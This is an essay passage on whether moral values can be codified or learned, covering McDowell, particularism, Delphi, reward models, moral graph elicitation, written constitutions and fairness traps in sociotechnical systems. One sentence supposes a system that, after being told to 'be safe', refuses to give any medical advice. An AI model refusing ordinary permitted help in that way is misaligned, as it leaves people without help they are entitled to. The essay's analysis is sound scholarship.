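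McDowell expects such lists to run into trouble because, however carefully people write down what virtue requires, cases will turn up in which applying the rules mechanically strikes them as wrong. Suppose a ward sister writes a rule that nobody may wake a sleeping patient except to give medicine. A patient's brother then arrives from abroad with an hour to spare, and she wakes the patient. She adds an exception for rare visitors, but the next patient with a rare visitor hasn't slept for two nights, so she lets him sleep. She hasn't changed her mind, because she would have given the same answers on the first day if anyone had asked her about these cases.

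This argument appeals to experience and does not prove that a complete code is impossible. A critic could reply that the exceptions might eventually run out, and McDowell says only that a complete code should look quite implausible to anyone without a prejudice in its favour. His weaker claim is enough for most purposes, because no ward sister could write a rule with two thousand exceptions, even though the rule would be finite.

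A further difficulty is that someone must notice which facts matter before they can apply a rule. McDowell describes someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Both the party and the friend's trouble give her a reason to act, and her good judgement shows in which one stands out to her. McDowell denies that anyone could replace this judgement with a ranking of concerns drawn up in advance. A formal model needs a list of relevant facts before it can rank or weigh anything. The ward's rule did not cover a brother from abroad, and deciding well in that case depended mostly on noticing that he mattered.

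### Adding 2

McDowell argues that a person can be consistent in calling one act kind and another unkind without following a complete rule. Many people feel that there must be such a rule, even if nobody can state it, because otherwise the person would seem to be just reacting. McDowell calls this a prejudice about rationality, and uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue against it.

A teacher tells a pupil to start at 2 and keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then 1004 and 1008. When the teacher protests, the pupil says that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits the formula 2n, where n is the position in the series. It also fits a formula that gives 2n for the first 500 places and 4n − 1000 after that. The teacher could tell him to add the same amount each time, but the pupil might understand "the same amount" to mean 2 up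 to 1000 and 4 after that. Any further instruction would also be open to misunderstanding.

McDowell accepts that everyone is rightly confident that a normal pupil will write 1002, but he denies that this confidence rests on a mental mechanism that produces the right answers. He quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who says that people go on using words in the same way because they share interests, feelings, a sense of humour and a sense of what resembles what. Wittgenstein called this shared background "forms of life".

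The example matters most for hard cases. Suppose two nurses disagree about whether it would be kind to tell a dying man that his dog has died. One of them runs out of arguments and says, "But don't you see?" According to the prejudice, either she is relying on a formula that she could in principle spell out, or there is no right answer and she is only making a decision. McDowell rejects both options. She may be seeing correctly what kindness requires, and a good description of the man's situation may help her colleague see it too, even though she has no argument that he must accept.

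But Wittgenstein's example can't by itself show that kindness can't be codified, because it applies equally to adding 2, which anyone can write as a formula and a calculator can carry out. McDowell accepts this. He grants that people can explain each step of the series by deducing it from a general rule, and says only that even deduction depends on a shared sense of what counts as the same. The example therefore removes a reason to think kindness must have a code, but the positive case against a code still has to come from examples like the ward sister's.

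Arithmetic also gives us reason to think that partial models can be useful. If every rule depends on shared practice, then so do the rules a calculator follows, and those rules are useful despite that dependence.

### Reasons that change sides

McDowell's argument leaves room for more modest rules, such as that giving people pleasure always counts in favour of an act, even if it doesn't always settle the matter. Jonathan Dancy rejects even these rules. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, quotes Dancy's claim that a change of context can reverse the "practical polarity" of any consideration, so that it counts for an act in one case and against it in another. For example, the fact that a joke will make everyone laugh is usually a reason to tell it, but if the joke is about a colleague's stammer, the laughter makes telling it worse.

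A critic might say that the true reason was harmless laughter, and that it always counts in favour of an action. Dancy's supporters can then look for a case in which it counts against one, such as laughter during a minute's silence. The critic can refine the description again, and it is hard to say in advance whether this would ever end.

Dancy's view is a form of particularism, which holds that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* regards a cautious version as perhaps the strongest that particularists can defend. This version allows that there may be some true moral principles, but holds that good moral judgement doesn't depend on having a suitable supply of them, and that a perfect judge would need far more than principles and the ability to apply them.

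Even if Dancy is right that the same reason can count for an action in one case and against it in another, a finite rule might still describe when it does each. Two switches on a staircase often control the same light. Pressing the downstairs switch turns the light on or off depending on the position of the upstairs one, but a four-line table can list exactly when the light is on. A reason's effect could likewise depend on context in a way that a fairly short rule describes.

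Dancy's claim counts against one common sort of formal model, in which each feature has a fixed weight. In Osman and d'Inverno's alignment score, a property with positive importance always raises the total. A community can set new weights for a new context, but somebody has to notice that the context is new. On the ward, too, the difficulty was noticing that this visitor was different.

### Is there a pattern to learn?

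Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) give the main reply to the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They describe someone who hears that an act involved breaking a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that it was necessary to save a life, and decides it was right. Later she learns that many more people died because of the broken promise, and returns to her first verdict. Each time, she changes her mind because of a fact she could state without moral words.

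Jackson, Pettit and Smith then ask how anyone learns moral words. Children hear adults call a limited number of acts kind or unkind, and afterwards they apply the words to new acts, mostly as adults would. If the kind acts had nothing in common, the children would have no pattern to learn, so there must be one. Tsu (2013) explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* that this reply relies on the principle that a word applies to things because of how those things are. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept that a reason for an act in one case may be a reason against it in another, because a pattern can include such changes, as the table for the staircase light does.

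Children need much more than examples to learn which acts are kind. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe an act, such as whether it breaks a promise and whether it saves a life. There are then 1,024 possible types of act. A child who has heard the verdict on 50 of them has 974 left. She could sort those into kind and unkind in 2^974 ways, a number with 294 digits, and all of these fit what she has heard. If children still agree about the next case, they must share a strong tendency to find some groupings natural and others bizarre.

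Both sides can use this result. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can say that the shared tendency leads children to the pattern in the facts. McDowell says that teaching changes which similarities a pupil notices, against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life. He finds it harder to believe that a pupil who has seen so few examples could guess a universal formula that no adult can state. But children learn rules of grammar that few adults could state, so a pattern can guide people who cannot put it into words.

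Nate Jackson (2016) agrees that particularists would face a serious objection if they couldn't explain moral education, and suggests that they borrow an explanation from Dewey. This would connect the two arguments, because a child who tries doing what she thinks is kind and sees how people respond is testing a hypothesis.

Particularists can also answer that kind acts do have something in common, their kindness, but that only someone who shares the evaluative outlook can see it. The word "weed" works a little like this. A botanist may find nothing that unites ground elder, a poppy in a wheat field and an oak seedling in a gutter, while a gardener sees at once that all three are weeds. But the botanist could learn what gardeners and farmers want from their land, and then pick out weeds fairly well without caring about gardens. The particularist has to say that kindness is different because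 someone who knew all about what kind people want and do, but had no feeling for kindness, would still misjudge new cases. That may be true, but the way children learn the word "kind" doesn't establish it.

Philosophers call the view that right or kind acts share no describable pattern "shapelessness". Tsu argues only that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not refuted it and that there is some good reason to believe it. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that general factors not specific to values can explain why evaluative words seem impossible to capture in plain description. "Heavy" is not a moral word, yet a heavy mouse and a heavy lorry have no particular weight in common, even though both can be weighed.

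People agree about kindness using finite brains that respond to ordinary facts, such as a tone of voice or a facial expression, so their judgements of kindness probably follow some finite pattern, even if nobody can write it down. McDowell himself allows that facts about someone's physiology might give scientific grounds for predicting what she will do. But the same physiology produces her mistakes, so a perfect description of it would predict what she calls kind without showing whether she is right. Developers who train a model on people's judgements rely on such a pattern, which includes their mistakes. The arguments for shapelessness therefore give little reason to think that people's judgements have no pattern, and they leave open whether the values themselves have one.

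### What a partial model can still do

McDowell's own account of teaching has a place for partial models. He agrees with Aristotle that the best generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part. He says that people teach someone how to live by using generalisations that are "approximate at best", and by giving examples with an "and so on" that relies on the listener having caught on. The ward sister's rule about sleeping patients is one such generalisation, and would be a good thing to tell a new nurse in her first week.

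The Stanford Encyclopedia entry is more critical of moral principles, calling them at best crutches that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need and that might even lead her into error. But not everyone who works in a hospital is a perfect moral judge. A tired nurse at the end of a night shift may do better by following the rule than by trusting her sensitivity, even if the rule sometimes leads her to let a patient sleep when she should have woken him.

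Boenink and Kudina don't want their approach to replace the others. They admit that studying practices takes a lot of time, gives researchers a larger role in interpreting what other people value, and produces detailed findings that policymakers may struggle to use. They recommend a list of stated values when a situation is widely regarded as wrong and people need minimum requirements. Studying practices helps more when the situation is already acceptable and people want to do better than the minimum.

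Some values also seem easier to work with than others. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* reports that designers have ample experience and proven approaches for safety, and more recently for sustainability, but have only just begun to work on responsibility and democracy. This assessment comes from people who promote the method, so it may be slightly too optimistic about safety. But it makes sense that designers would get further with safety, because its failures include injuries such as broken bones, which people can count even if their outlooks differ widely.

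Stated rules can also help correct a practice that has gone wrong, a point that gets little attention in either argument. A shared way of life can include shared prejudices, and experienced people may teach these to newcomers along with their skill. Boenink and Kudina note that doctors and patients came to value autonomy over many years, and that many countries then wrote it into law. A doctor can't learn from such a law how to treat Mr Smith. But a patient whose doctor still prefers to decide everything for her can appeal to it without first persuading him to share her view.

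Uncodifiability causes more trouble when no competent person is applying the rule. McDowell's "and so on" relies on a listener who understands what the examples were for, and a program that follows the ward sister's rule will let the patient sleep through his brother's visit. A speed limit avoids much of this problem because it forbids one thing and leaves the rest to the driver, who still slows down in fog. The tool planned for the Hospital del Mar would be similar, since it would comment on an action and leave the decision to staff. An app that blocks a member's request for help makes the decision itself. If she has asked for too much help this month because her child is in hospital, nobody will notice unless the app's makers have given her a way to reach someone who can approve the request.

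## The case for learning values instead of defining them

The ward sister who keeps finding exceptions to her rule about sleeping patients could stop writing rules. Instead, she could read descriptions of a few thousand nights on the ward and say each time whether she would wake the patient, and a program could be trained to predict her answers. She can recognise the right decision even when she can't state a rule that produces it, so her answers contain knowledge that her rules leave out. Programs trained on labelled photographs already recognise faces, although nobody can write down what makes a face look like a particular person's. People who favour learned models expect values to work similarly. This requires people's judgements to follow some pattern, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue they must, but nobody has to know what the pattern is.

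### Delphi

The best-documented attempt to do this for morality in general is Delphi, a system that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) say they worked from examples partly because general rules can conflict in particular situations. For instance, a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting loved ones when a lie would spare a loved one's feelings. They also argue that researchers who start from principles have to choose which ones to consider, and so put more of their own morality into the system than researchers who start from many other people's judgements. They admit that some of their own choices still influenced the system.

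Jiang and colleagues took their approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 presenting varied cases to various people and looking for patterns in their verdicts, but never tried it. They started with a language model that already had some training in common sense, and trained it further on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, made mostly by educated white Americans doing small online tasks for pay. A user could type in a situation and get a short verdict. Killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save a child was okay, and killing a bear to please a child was wrong. Nobody had programmed a rule about bears, and the verdict changed with the reason for the act, which a fixed weight for killing would not allow.

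Delphi's verdicts matched the paid workers' labels for 92.8% of situations that were not in its training data. OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model from 2023 without this special training, matched 79.5%. When trained on only a thousandth of the examples, Delphi still reached 86.9%, which suggests that much of the pattern was fairly simple.

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlooks. Its answers put personal freedom, care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, roughly as young, liberal, highly educated Westerners do. The workers who supplied the labels probably had much the same outlook. Some answers also contradicted one another, since Delphi rejected every item in favour of harming one person for the greater good but classed diverting a runaway streetcar from five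 workers towards one as acceptable. It also classed 11 of 16 merely odd acts as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad.

Jiang and colleagues found biases in Delphi themselves. They wrote about 8,000 statements that a particular group of people has a particular human right, such as that poor people have the right to own property, and Delphi rejected 1.3% of them. When they changed the wording to say that people *should* have the right, it rejected 0.2%. The labels apparently reflected both how the world treats poor people and how the workers thought it should treat them, and a small change of wording affected which of these showed in Delphi's answers.

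To reduce such errors, Jiang and colleagues collected new judgements on questions that Delphi had got wrong, which brought the 1.3% down to 0.7%. They also built a version that combines Delphi's verdicts with ten general moral rules and looks for the conclusion that leaves the fewest contradictions among them. It was meant to help with questions that people rarely get wrong, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. Like Rawls, they had made the case for learning from examples but came to think that examples were not enough. Rawls had concluded that principles must correct judgements as well as the reverse.

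Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that greater accuracy would not fix a system that learns ethical judgements from text. They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess came very close. The ox had a true weight, so guesses that were too high could cancel those that were too low. But in parts of Europe most people hold hostile views of Roma, and averaging their judgements would only reproduce the hostility. In the past, people have changed such views by arguing with the majority who held them, but they can't argue with a trained model.

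Talat and colleagues also reject the claim that Delphi merely describes what people think. Delphi's output was that an act is wrong, not that 70% of the workers thought it was wrong. They are right, though a developer could easily change the output to a percentage. Fraser and colleagues consider that change and doubt that it would help much, because we can't work out how a machine should act just from knowing how opinion divides.

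Talat and colleagues prefer a machine that has safety features but makes no moral judgements, like a car with a seat belt. But it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a chatbot when a user asks whether to move her father into a care home. Any useful reply will favour some considerations over others, and even refusing to discuss the matter reflects a view about what is good for her.

### What a reward model stores

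Developers usually train a chatbot's reward model on comparisons instead of verdicts, asking raters which of two answers to the same question is better. The standard formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Each answer gets a score, written rA for answer A and rB for answer B, and the probability that a rater prefers A is

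P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Only the gap between the scores matters. If the gap is 0, raters are equally likely to choose either answer. If A scores 1 point higher, they choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. During training, a program adjusts the function that produces the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The function computes a score from the text of an answer, so it can also score answers that no rater has seen. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers with high scores.

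Suppose a man asks a chatbot what it thinks of his novel, which is bad. One answer bluntly tells him so. The other praises the dialogue and suggests a writing course. Of a hundred raters, 60 always prefer the blunt answer and 40 always prefer the tactful one. The best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, because that makes the formula equal 0.6.

The model now predicts the vote exactly. But it would store the same 0.41 for a hundred people who hardly cared and who each chose the blunt answer six times out of ten. The score looks like a mild preference that everyone shares, when in fact two groups disagree strongly. If the developer trains the chatbot hard on this score, it will give nearly everyone the blunt answer. That would do little harm among people who hardly cared, but 40% of the divided group would keep getting the answer they didn't want.

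Defenders of preference models can fairly blame this on pooling the choices, not on learning from preferences. If the developer records who chose what and asks each rater about ten such pairs, the developer can tell the two populations apart. In the divided population, 60 people choose the blunt answer every time and 40 never do. In the indifferent one, about nine people in ten choose it four to eight times. The developer could then fit a separate score for each group, and some researchers already build models that allow for differences between users.

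This corrects the description, but the developer still has a decision to make. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time can try to find out what that person wants. But a single guide for writing tutors, drafted with the chatbot's help, has to give everyone the same advice about honesty and tact, and the two groups' scores don't show what that advice should be.

### How researchers use preferences

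*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* suggests that few researchers in this field discuss such questions. In it, Andrew Smart and colleagues examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They report that 79% don't define or describe values, 90% treat values as measurable, 82% use preferences to represent them and 91% don't specify whose values. At least 69% of the papers must therefore treat values as measurable without defining or describing them.

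These figures need some caution. Smart and colleagues started from four heavily cited papers and collected others that cited them. At least three of the four are about learning from human preferences or feedback, so the sample was likely to feature preferences heavily. It also stops at 2024, which leaves out most recent work on alternatives.

Two people read each paper, and they agreed only 52.8% of the time on whether its account of values was thick (descriptive and set in a social context) or thin (purely a matter of calculation). The finding that 66% of papers were thin and 3% thick is therefore weak evidence. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the figures in their table average about 70%.

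Readers agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defines values, though two readers who each answered "no" at random for 79% of the papers would agree 67% of the time. Agreement was much better on whether values are measurable (88.8%) and on whether preferences stand for them (85.5%). The claim about preferences is therefore better supported than the claim about definitions, at least for the kind of paper in the sample.

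Smart and colleagues build on Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), who call the dominant approach "preferentist" and say it assumes that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that training AI on preference data is a sound way to make it safe.

A developer doesn't have to accept all of this to use a reward model. She might think people are often irrational and have values that go well beyond their preferences, yet still find comparisons the most practical way to improve a chatbot's explanation of photosynthesis. By Lusk and Elliott's standard of adequacy for purpose, the reward model could be good enough for that job but not for training a chatbot to advise someone on whether to leave her husband. But a general-purpose chatbot does both, and is often trained for both with the same reward model.

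Comparisons also have an advantage over asking people for their values, because people can judge which option is better without being able to explain the values behind that judgment. The designers who struggled to explain how values affected their decisions could probably still have said which of two designs was better. A rater who has never thought about tact can still see that one answer is needlessly cruel.

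### Thick models of value

Zhi-Xuan is also a main contributor to *Full-Stack Alignment*, where Joe Edelman and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative. They first object that preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice. Someone who puts her career ahead of her relationships produces the same data whether she is ambitious or giving in to family pressure. Economists have tried to repair this by leaving out choices people make when addicted or badly informed. But someone then has to decide what counts as addiction or enough information, and can't do so from the preferences alone.

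A ranking also leaves out reasons. Suppose one group wants few limits on speech because open debate helps people find the truth, and another wants more limits because some speech attacks people's dignity. A preference model records two opposite rankings, much as it would for a disagreement about ice cream, and omits the reasons the groups could use to persuade each other or find a compromise. Edelman and colleagues add that individual preferences represent shared practices poorly. People bow or applaud because that is how one shows respect or appreciation in a given place, and a model that gives each person a private reward for clapping leaves this out.

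They are equally critical of writing values down in ordinary language and leaving a language model to interpret them. If a system is told to be helpful and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, it could give her the answers so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the concepts and leave the answers to her. The instruction doesn't specify which of these counts as helpful. A developer who adds "but be safe" after an accident may find that the system refuses to give any medical advice. When members of the public contribute the text, they often supply slogans, which may show whose side they are on more clearly than what they care about.

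Edelman and colleagues want models that avoid both sets of problems. Such a model should distinguish values from passing tastes, fads and addictions. It should also represent what groups value together as well as what individuals want, and include enough of the reasons behind a value to guide decisions in new situations. They call these models thick, and compare them to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences without dictating what they say.

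In Moral Graph Elicitation, a method developed by Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should reply to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A participant may begin with a firm instruction, such as telling her not to do it because of what the Bible says. The model then asks what the participant would pay attention to in choosing a good reply. On reflection, some participants who began this way mentioned whether the girl could talk to trusted people with more life experience. The system records a value as a list of such things to pay attention to, leaving out any that matter only as a means to something else.

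Participants then look at pairs of these values and judge whether a person in this situation would become wiser by following one instead of the other. Their judgements form a graph, which an algorithm uses to pick out the group's wisest values. A developer could then use these values to write or select replies, although that is not part of the method. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

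The method might do better than a reward model with the bad novel, because it could reveal a concern the raters share, which a gap of 0.41 can't show. Edelman and colleagues give the example of honesty and tact, which a broader value, respect for the other person, could reconcile by explaining when each should come first. Raters who wanted bluntness might care whether the man is about to spend his savings on printing the book, and those who wanted tact might agree that this matters.

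The method may not treat the first participant fairly. He may believe that abortion is wrong, and a value about talking to trusted people doesn't express this belief. The method filters out his opening statement as ideology or mere preference. Someone who shares his view could say that this removes the moral part and keeps the part everyone finds agreeable. The interviewer may also have led him to that value. Edelman and colleagues warn that when people develop their values in long conversations with AI systems, it becomes hard to separate what they would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted, and this warning applies to their own example too.

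The 89% is an encouraging sign that people would accept the result, but it doesn't show that the resulting replies would be better. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

### The defence of written constitutions

The main alternative to preferences in current practice is written text, which Edelman and colleagues criticise. A developer writes a document in ordinary language, often called a constitution or model specification, that states how its models should behave, and uses it to train or guide them. Edelman and colleagues cite Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec as examples. They grant that text is flexible, easy to update and accessible to people without technical training.

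The last of these advantages matters more than they acknowledge. The tenants' group that could campaign against awarding ten points for each year of waiting could also campaign against a sentence in a constitution. It could do very little about a reward model, because what the model has learned is spread across an enormous number of numerical settings that nobody can read.

Their complaint that text has no structure also seems too strong. They exempt law because it has precedents, procedures for interpretation and duties attached to particular roles, but law consists largely of text. A constitution could likewise include reasons for each principle, rules for which one prevails in a conflict and some worked hard cases. A sentence explaining that helping a student usually means helping her learn would deal with the take-home exam. A constitution like this would have much of what Edelman and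 colleagues want from a thick model.

A stronger objection to learning values is that nobody can verify that a language model has picked up the intended structure. A developer can write an excellent explanation of helpfulness and still not know whether the model will follow it in an unfamiliar case. But a moral graph has the same problem if a language model has to turn the winning values into replies.

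One way to find out what values a model has learned is to examine its behaviour. In *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic took 700,000 conversations that people had with the company's chatbot, Claude, during one week of February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the replies called for interpretation and not just facts. They then had a Claude model label the values in each reply, defined as any considerations about what is good or right that seemed to influence it. Human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the labels in a sample.

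The researchers found 3,307 values. Anthropic had trained Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and many of the values look like versions of these three suited to particular settings. "Historical accuracy" was especially common in discussions of controversial events, and "healthy boundaries" in advice about relationships. Autonomy appeared as "patient autonomy" in healthcare and "learner autonomy" in education. This partly answers the worry that a few broad principles can't guide a model in specific situations.

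The labels don't show that Claude applied the values well. A reply labelled "patient autonomy" can still be the wrong thing to tell Mr Smith on his third visit in three weeks. Models from the same family also produced both the labels and the replies. The human check makes gross errors unlikely, but it is easier to agree that a label suits a conversation than to notice that a value is missing.

Models can also show values that probably nobody chose. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) gave three models from different companies 5,728 dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit. Each dilemma had two options, and one of the three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had earlier named the main value behind each option. The researchers sorted these values into four broad kinds, concerned with growth, connection, security and achievement. They calculated how often each model chose one kind over another, then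 averaged each kind's results against the other three. All three models consistently favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection.

A high winning rate doesn't prove the advice was bad. Perhaps people mostly post about friendships they would be better off leaving. But if a developer had written in a constitution that models should generally put self-development before other people, somebody would surely have objected. The preference could enter through training without anyone having to defend it, and researchers found it only because they looked for it.

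### Do good predictions amount to fit?

Delphi's 92.8% score measures how closely its verdicts match those of particular people, so it is evidence of fit only to the extent that those people judge correctly.

For some values, a model that predicts people's judgements well is a good model of the value itself. Rudeness in libraries is an example, because whether it is rude to talk loudly there depends largely on what library users find rude. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although people there consider it unclean and offensive. Delphi was trained on Americans' judgements, and judgements from Indians would probably have corrected it. But if a model treats Roma unfairly because it was trained on the judgements of villagers who despise them, more judgements from the same villagers would not correct it.

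One reply is that the model should learn from better judges. If McDowell's kind person exists, a program that predicted her verdicts in every new case would capture kindness about as well as anything could. But somebody has to pick her out first, which takes some prior understanding of kindness. A developer who trains a model on examples has to decide whom to ask, and this is the same kind of choice that Osman and d'Inverno's engineers make when they write a definition. If Smart and colleagues are right that 91% of papers don't say whose values they mean, most researchers leave this choice unexplained. Even a well-chosen judge may not give one clear answer, since studies of how people would allocate donated kidneys have found that some change their minds when asked again.

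A single accuracy figure can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose the ward sister would wake a sleeping patient on 7 nights out of 100. A program that never wakes anybody would predict her decision correctly 93% of the time, slightly above Delphi's accuracy on its labels, but it would be wrong every time she would wake the patient, such as when a brother has come from abroad to visit.

Researchers have recently designed tests that distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is reaching them for the right reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes this distinction from Haas and colleagues, who warn that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that the usual test cases highlight the morally relevant facts in advance. It compares models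 with members of the public and professional philosophers on new cases that bury those facts among irrelevant details. This comes close to testing the skill that McDowell thought no list could replace, which is noticing what matters.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) altered cases in ways that should make no moral difference. The alterations changed how many features the eight models listed, but the models still identified largely the same morally relevant ones. That is a good sign, particularly after Delphi, whose verdicts could change with the phrasing of a question. But a model that overlooked the brother from abroad in every version of the story would be just as consistent, so the test can reveal random errors in what a model notices more easily than consistent ones.

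A further difficulty, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints instead of a single stable one. A good result may therefore describe only the standpoint that a particular question brought out. The overview also says that if moral competence requires motivation and concern for others, current language models don't have it.

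A model's lack of concern may not matter much for fit, just as a thermometer can give the right temperature without feeling warmth. The model does need to respond to the facts that make an act kind or fair, because that gives it a better chance of judging unfamiliar cases correctly. The ward sister could test this by writing new cases in which a visitor matters for a reason that never came up in training. She would have to mark the answers herself, or find someone whose judgement she trusted as much as her own.

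## What abstraction leaves out, and whether careful design can make up for it

A program could pass every test the ward sister set and still not make the ward kinder, because the night nurses might ignore its advice or follow it only for patients they liked. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that research on fair machine learning tends to overlook problems like this. Computer science students learn to treat a system as a black box, defined by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. This is called abstraction, and it lets them use a piece of code without knowing how it works inside. But Selbst and colleagues regard fairness and justice as properties of whole social systems, such as employment and criminal justice, so on their view a program can't be fair by itself.

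### Five traps

Selbst and colleagues describe five traps of abstracting too much. One is the framing trap, in which a designer leaves out part of the system that produces the outcome. In some American courts, a program estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, and a judge sees the estimate before deciding whether to release him. Suppose the program recommends releasing 70 of every 100 black defendants and 70 of every 100 white ones. If the judge follows every recommendation except that he detains 14 of the 70 black defendants recommended for release, the court releases 70 of every 100 white defendants and 56 of every 100 black ones. Equal release rates in the program's recommendations therefore don't guarantee equal rates in the court's decisions.

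*Science and Technology Studies*, a teaching text on the traps, adds that several fair components don't necessarily make a fair system. Suppose an employer hires only people who pass two tests, and half the men and half the women pass each one. If the same men pass both tests, while most of the women who pass one fail the other, the employer could hire 50 of every 100 men but only 10 of every 100 women.

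A tool designed for one setting can fail in another, a problem known as the portability trap. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied generators and light bulbs that engineers had developed in France and that failed in West Africa. The engineers hadn't considered how villagers might share a generator or how people paid for electricity. Similarly, a definition of fairness that suits hiring may not suit a court, or even transfer from one court to another, though programmers take pride in code that works anywhere.

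The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can express everything fairness means. In the United States, an employer can legally fire a woman for stealing but not because of her sex. A formula based only on who lost a job gives the same result in both cases. A programmer could add the reason for each dismissal to the data, but employers seldom write down an illegal reason.

New technology also changes how people behave, and designers who forget this fall into the ripple effect trap. One American risk assessment relied partly on a questionnaire that asked how many of a person's friends had been arrested. It is easy to guess which answer looks bad, so people may lie, and a program designed for honest answers will then give the wrong scores.

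Finally, a designer may overlook the possibility that the best answer needs no new technology. Selbst and colleagues call this the solutionism trap. For example, a court system that wants to jail fewer people before trial could release everyone charged with a nonviolent offence unless there is a special reason not to.

Leaving things out is not a fault in itself, as the speed limit shows. Selbst and colleagues accept that modelling every person and institution involved would lose the benefits of abstraction, so they suggest including at least one social element, such as the judge, along with the program. But a tool that models one county's judges won't suit the next county. Each county would need its own tool, and a poor county might well use its neighbour's even though it doesn't fit.

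### Adding the missing values

Green and Viljoen (2020), in *Algorithmic Realism*, trace such failures to a way of thinking they call algorithmic formalism. People who think this way regard their work as neutral, assume that algorithms suit any problem, and consider only what they can express in the language of algorithms, a habit Green and Viljoen call internalism. Programmers can easily measure speed and accuracy, so they judge an algorithm by these and give little attention to laws, customs and how people will actually use it.

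Traffic planning is their clearest example. For about a century, planners have relied on methods that assume more road capacity will reduce congestion. But drivers respond to a faster road by driving more, and the congestion returns. Planners could make no errors in their calculations and still give bad advice, because they treated the number of journeys as fixed.

Internalism also narrows the reforms that people consider. Some researchers who study court programs have described the rate of reoffending as a constraint outside their control. That makes sense when predicting who will reoffend next year, but a city can try to lower the rate, for example by offering social services to people at risk. Defenders of the court programs reply that an algorithm forces people to be explicit about trade-offs, as Abebe and colleagues argue of formal definitions in general. Green and Viljoen answer that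 it clarifies only the trade-offs someone has put into it. They seem right. The tenants' group can dispute the ten points given for each year of waiting, but the points table contains nothing about building more flats.

The LPE Project's *Algorithmic Imaginaries* makes the same criticism in political terms. If a method can't represent the political facts that make a situation unjust, people who rely on it will neither understand the injustice nor find a good remedy.

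An obvious response is to add whatever is missing, which Green and Viljoen call formalist incorporation. They quote a paper about an algorithm that a community had successfully resisted, which claims that the families' legitimate concerns "can be modeled as objectives within our general formulation". That may be true of concerns about something like travel times, but if the families objected to having an algorithm make the decision at all, no new objective would satisfy them.

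Green and Viljoen agree that additions of this kind can improve an algorithm, but they worry that an improved algorithm may make a bad practice look respectable. After researchers showed that face recognition systems were less accurate on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men, the main response was to make the systems less biased. One such effort collected facial images of homeless people of colour. A system that recognises everyone equally well can still help a government track its critics, and its fairness may make people less inclined to object.

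The argument is strong about the decision to use an algorithm, but weaker about what goes into one. A planner can estimate how much extra driving a new road will attract and add the estimate to the model, which would correct the mistake Green and Viljoen describe. But the old model contained no sign that anything was missing, so somebody had to discover the omission by looking at the roads.

Green and Viljoen take their remedy from the history of American law. In Lochner v. New York (1905), the Supreme Court rejected a limit on working hours because it interfered with the freedom to make contracts. Critics, later called legal realists, complained that judges were reasoning from general principles while ignoring conditions in workplaces. Legal rules survived, but by the 1950s law students were used to arguing about a law's social effects as well as its logic. Green and Viljoen want a similar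 change in computer science, so that ignoring how people will use an algorithm counts as negligence, just as failing to test its accuracy would. They would keep formal methods, since nobody could forecast the weather or run a water supply without them.

### Deciding not to build

People who think through how an algorithm will be used sometimes conclude that it shouldn't be built. A city's emergency medical service asked a data scientist working there to help its ambulances respond faster. The usual approach would have been an algorithm for deciding which ambulance to send. But the calls showed that crews were spending much of their time on people struggling with homelessness, mental illness or addiction, who needed social services more than urgent medical care. The service instead set up a new unit, travelling by bicycle or car, whose staff were specially trained to connect people to those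 services.

Green and Viljoen give no figures for response times after the change, so it is hard to say how well the unit worked. But the case shows how a better dispatch algorithm could have missed the problem. The case is hardly an argument against measurement, because the service used its records of past calls to decide when and where to run the unit.

Selbst and colleagues describe two situations in which modelling won't work, however many approximations the designers make. In the first, people are still fighting over what fairness means, and writing code locks in one side's answer. In the second, the setting is too complex for anyone to collect and process enough information about it. They advise designers to consider the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything.

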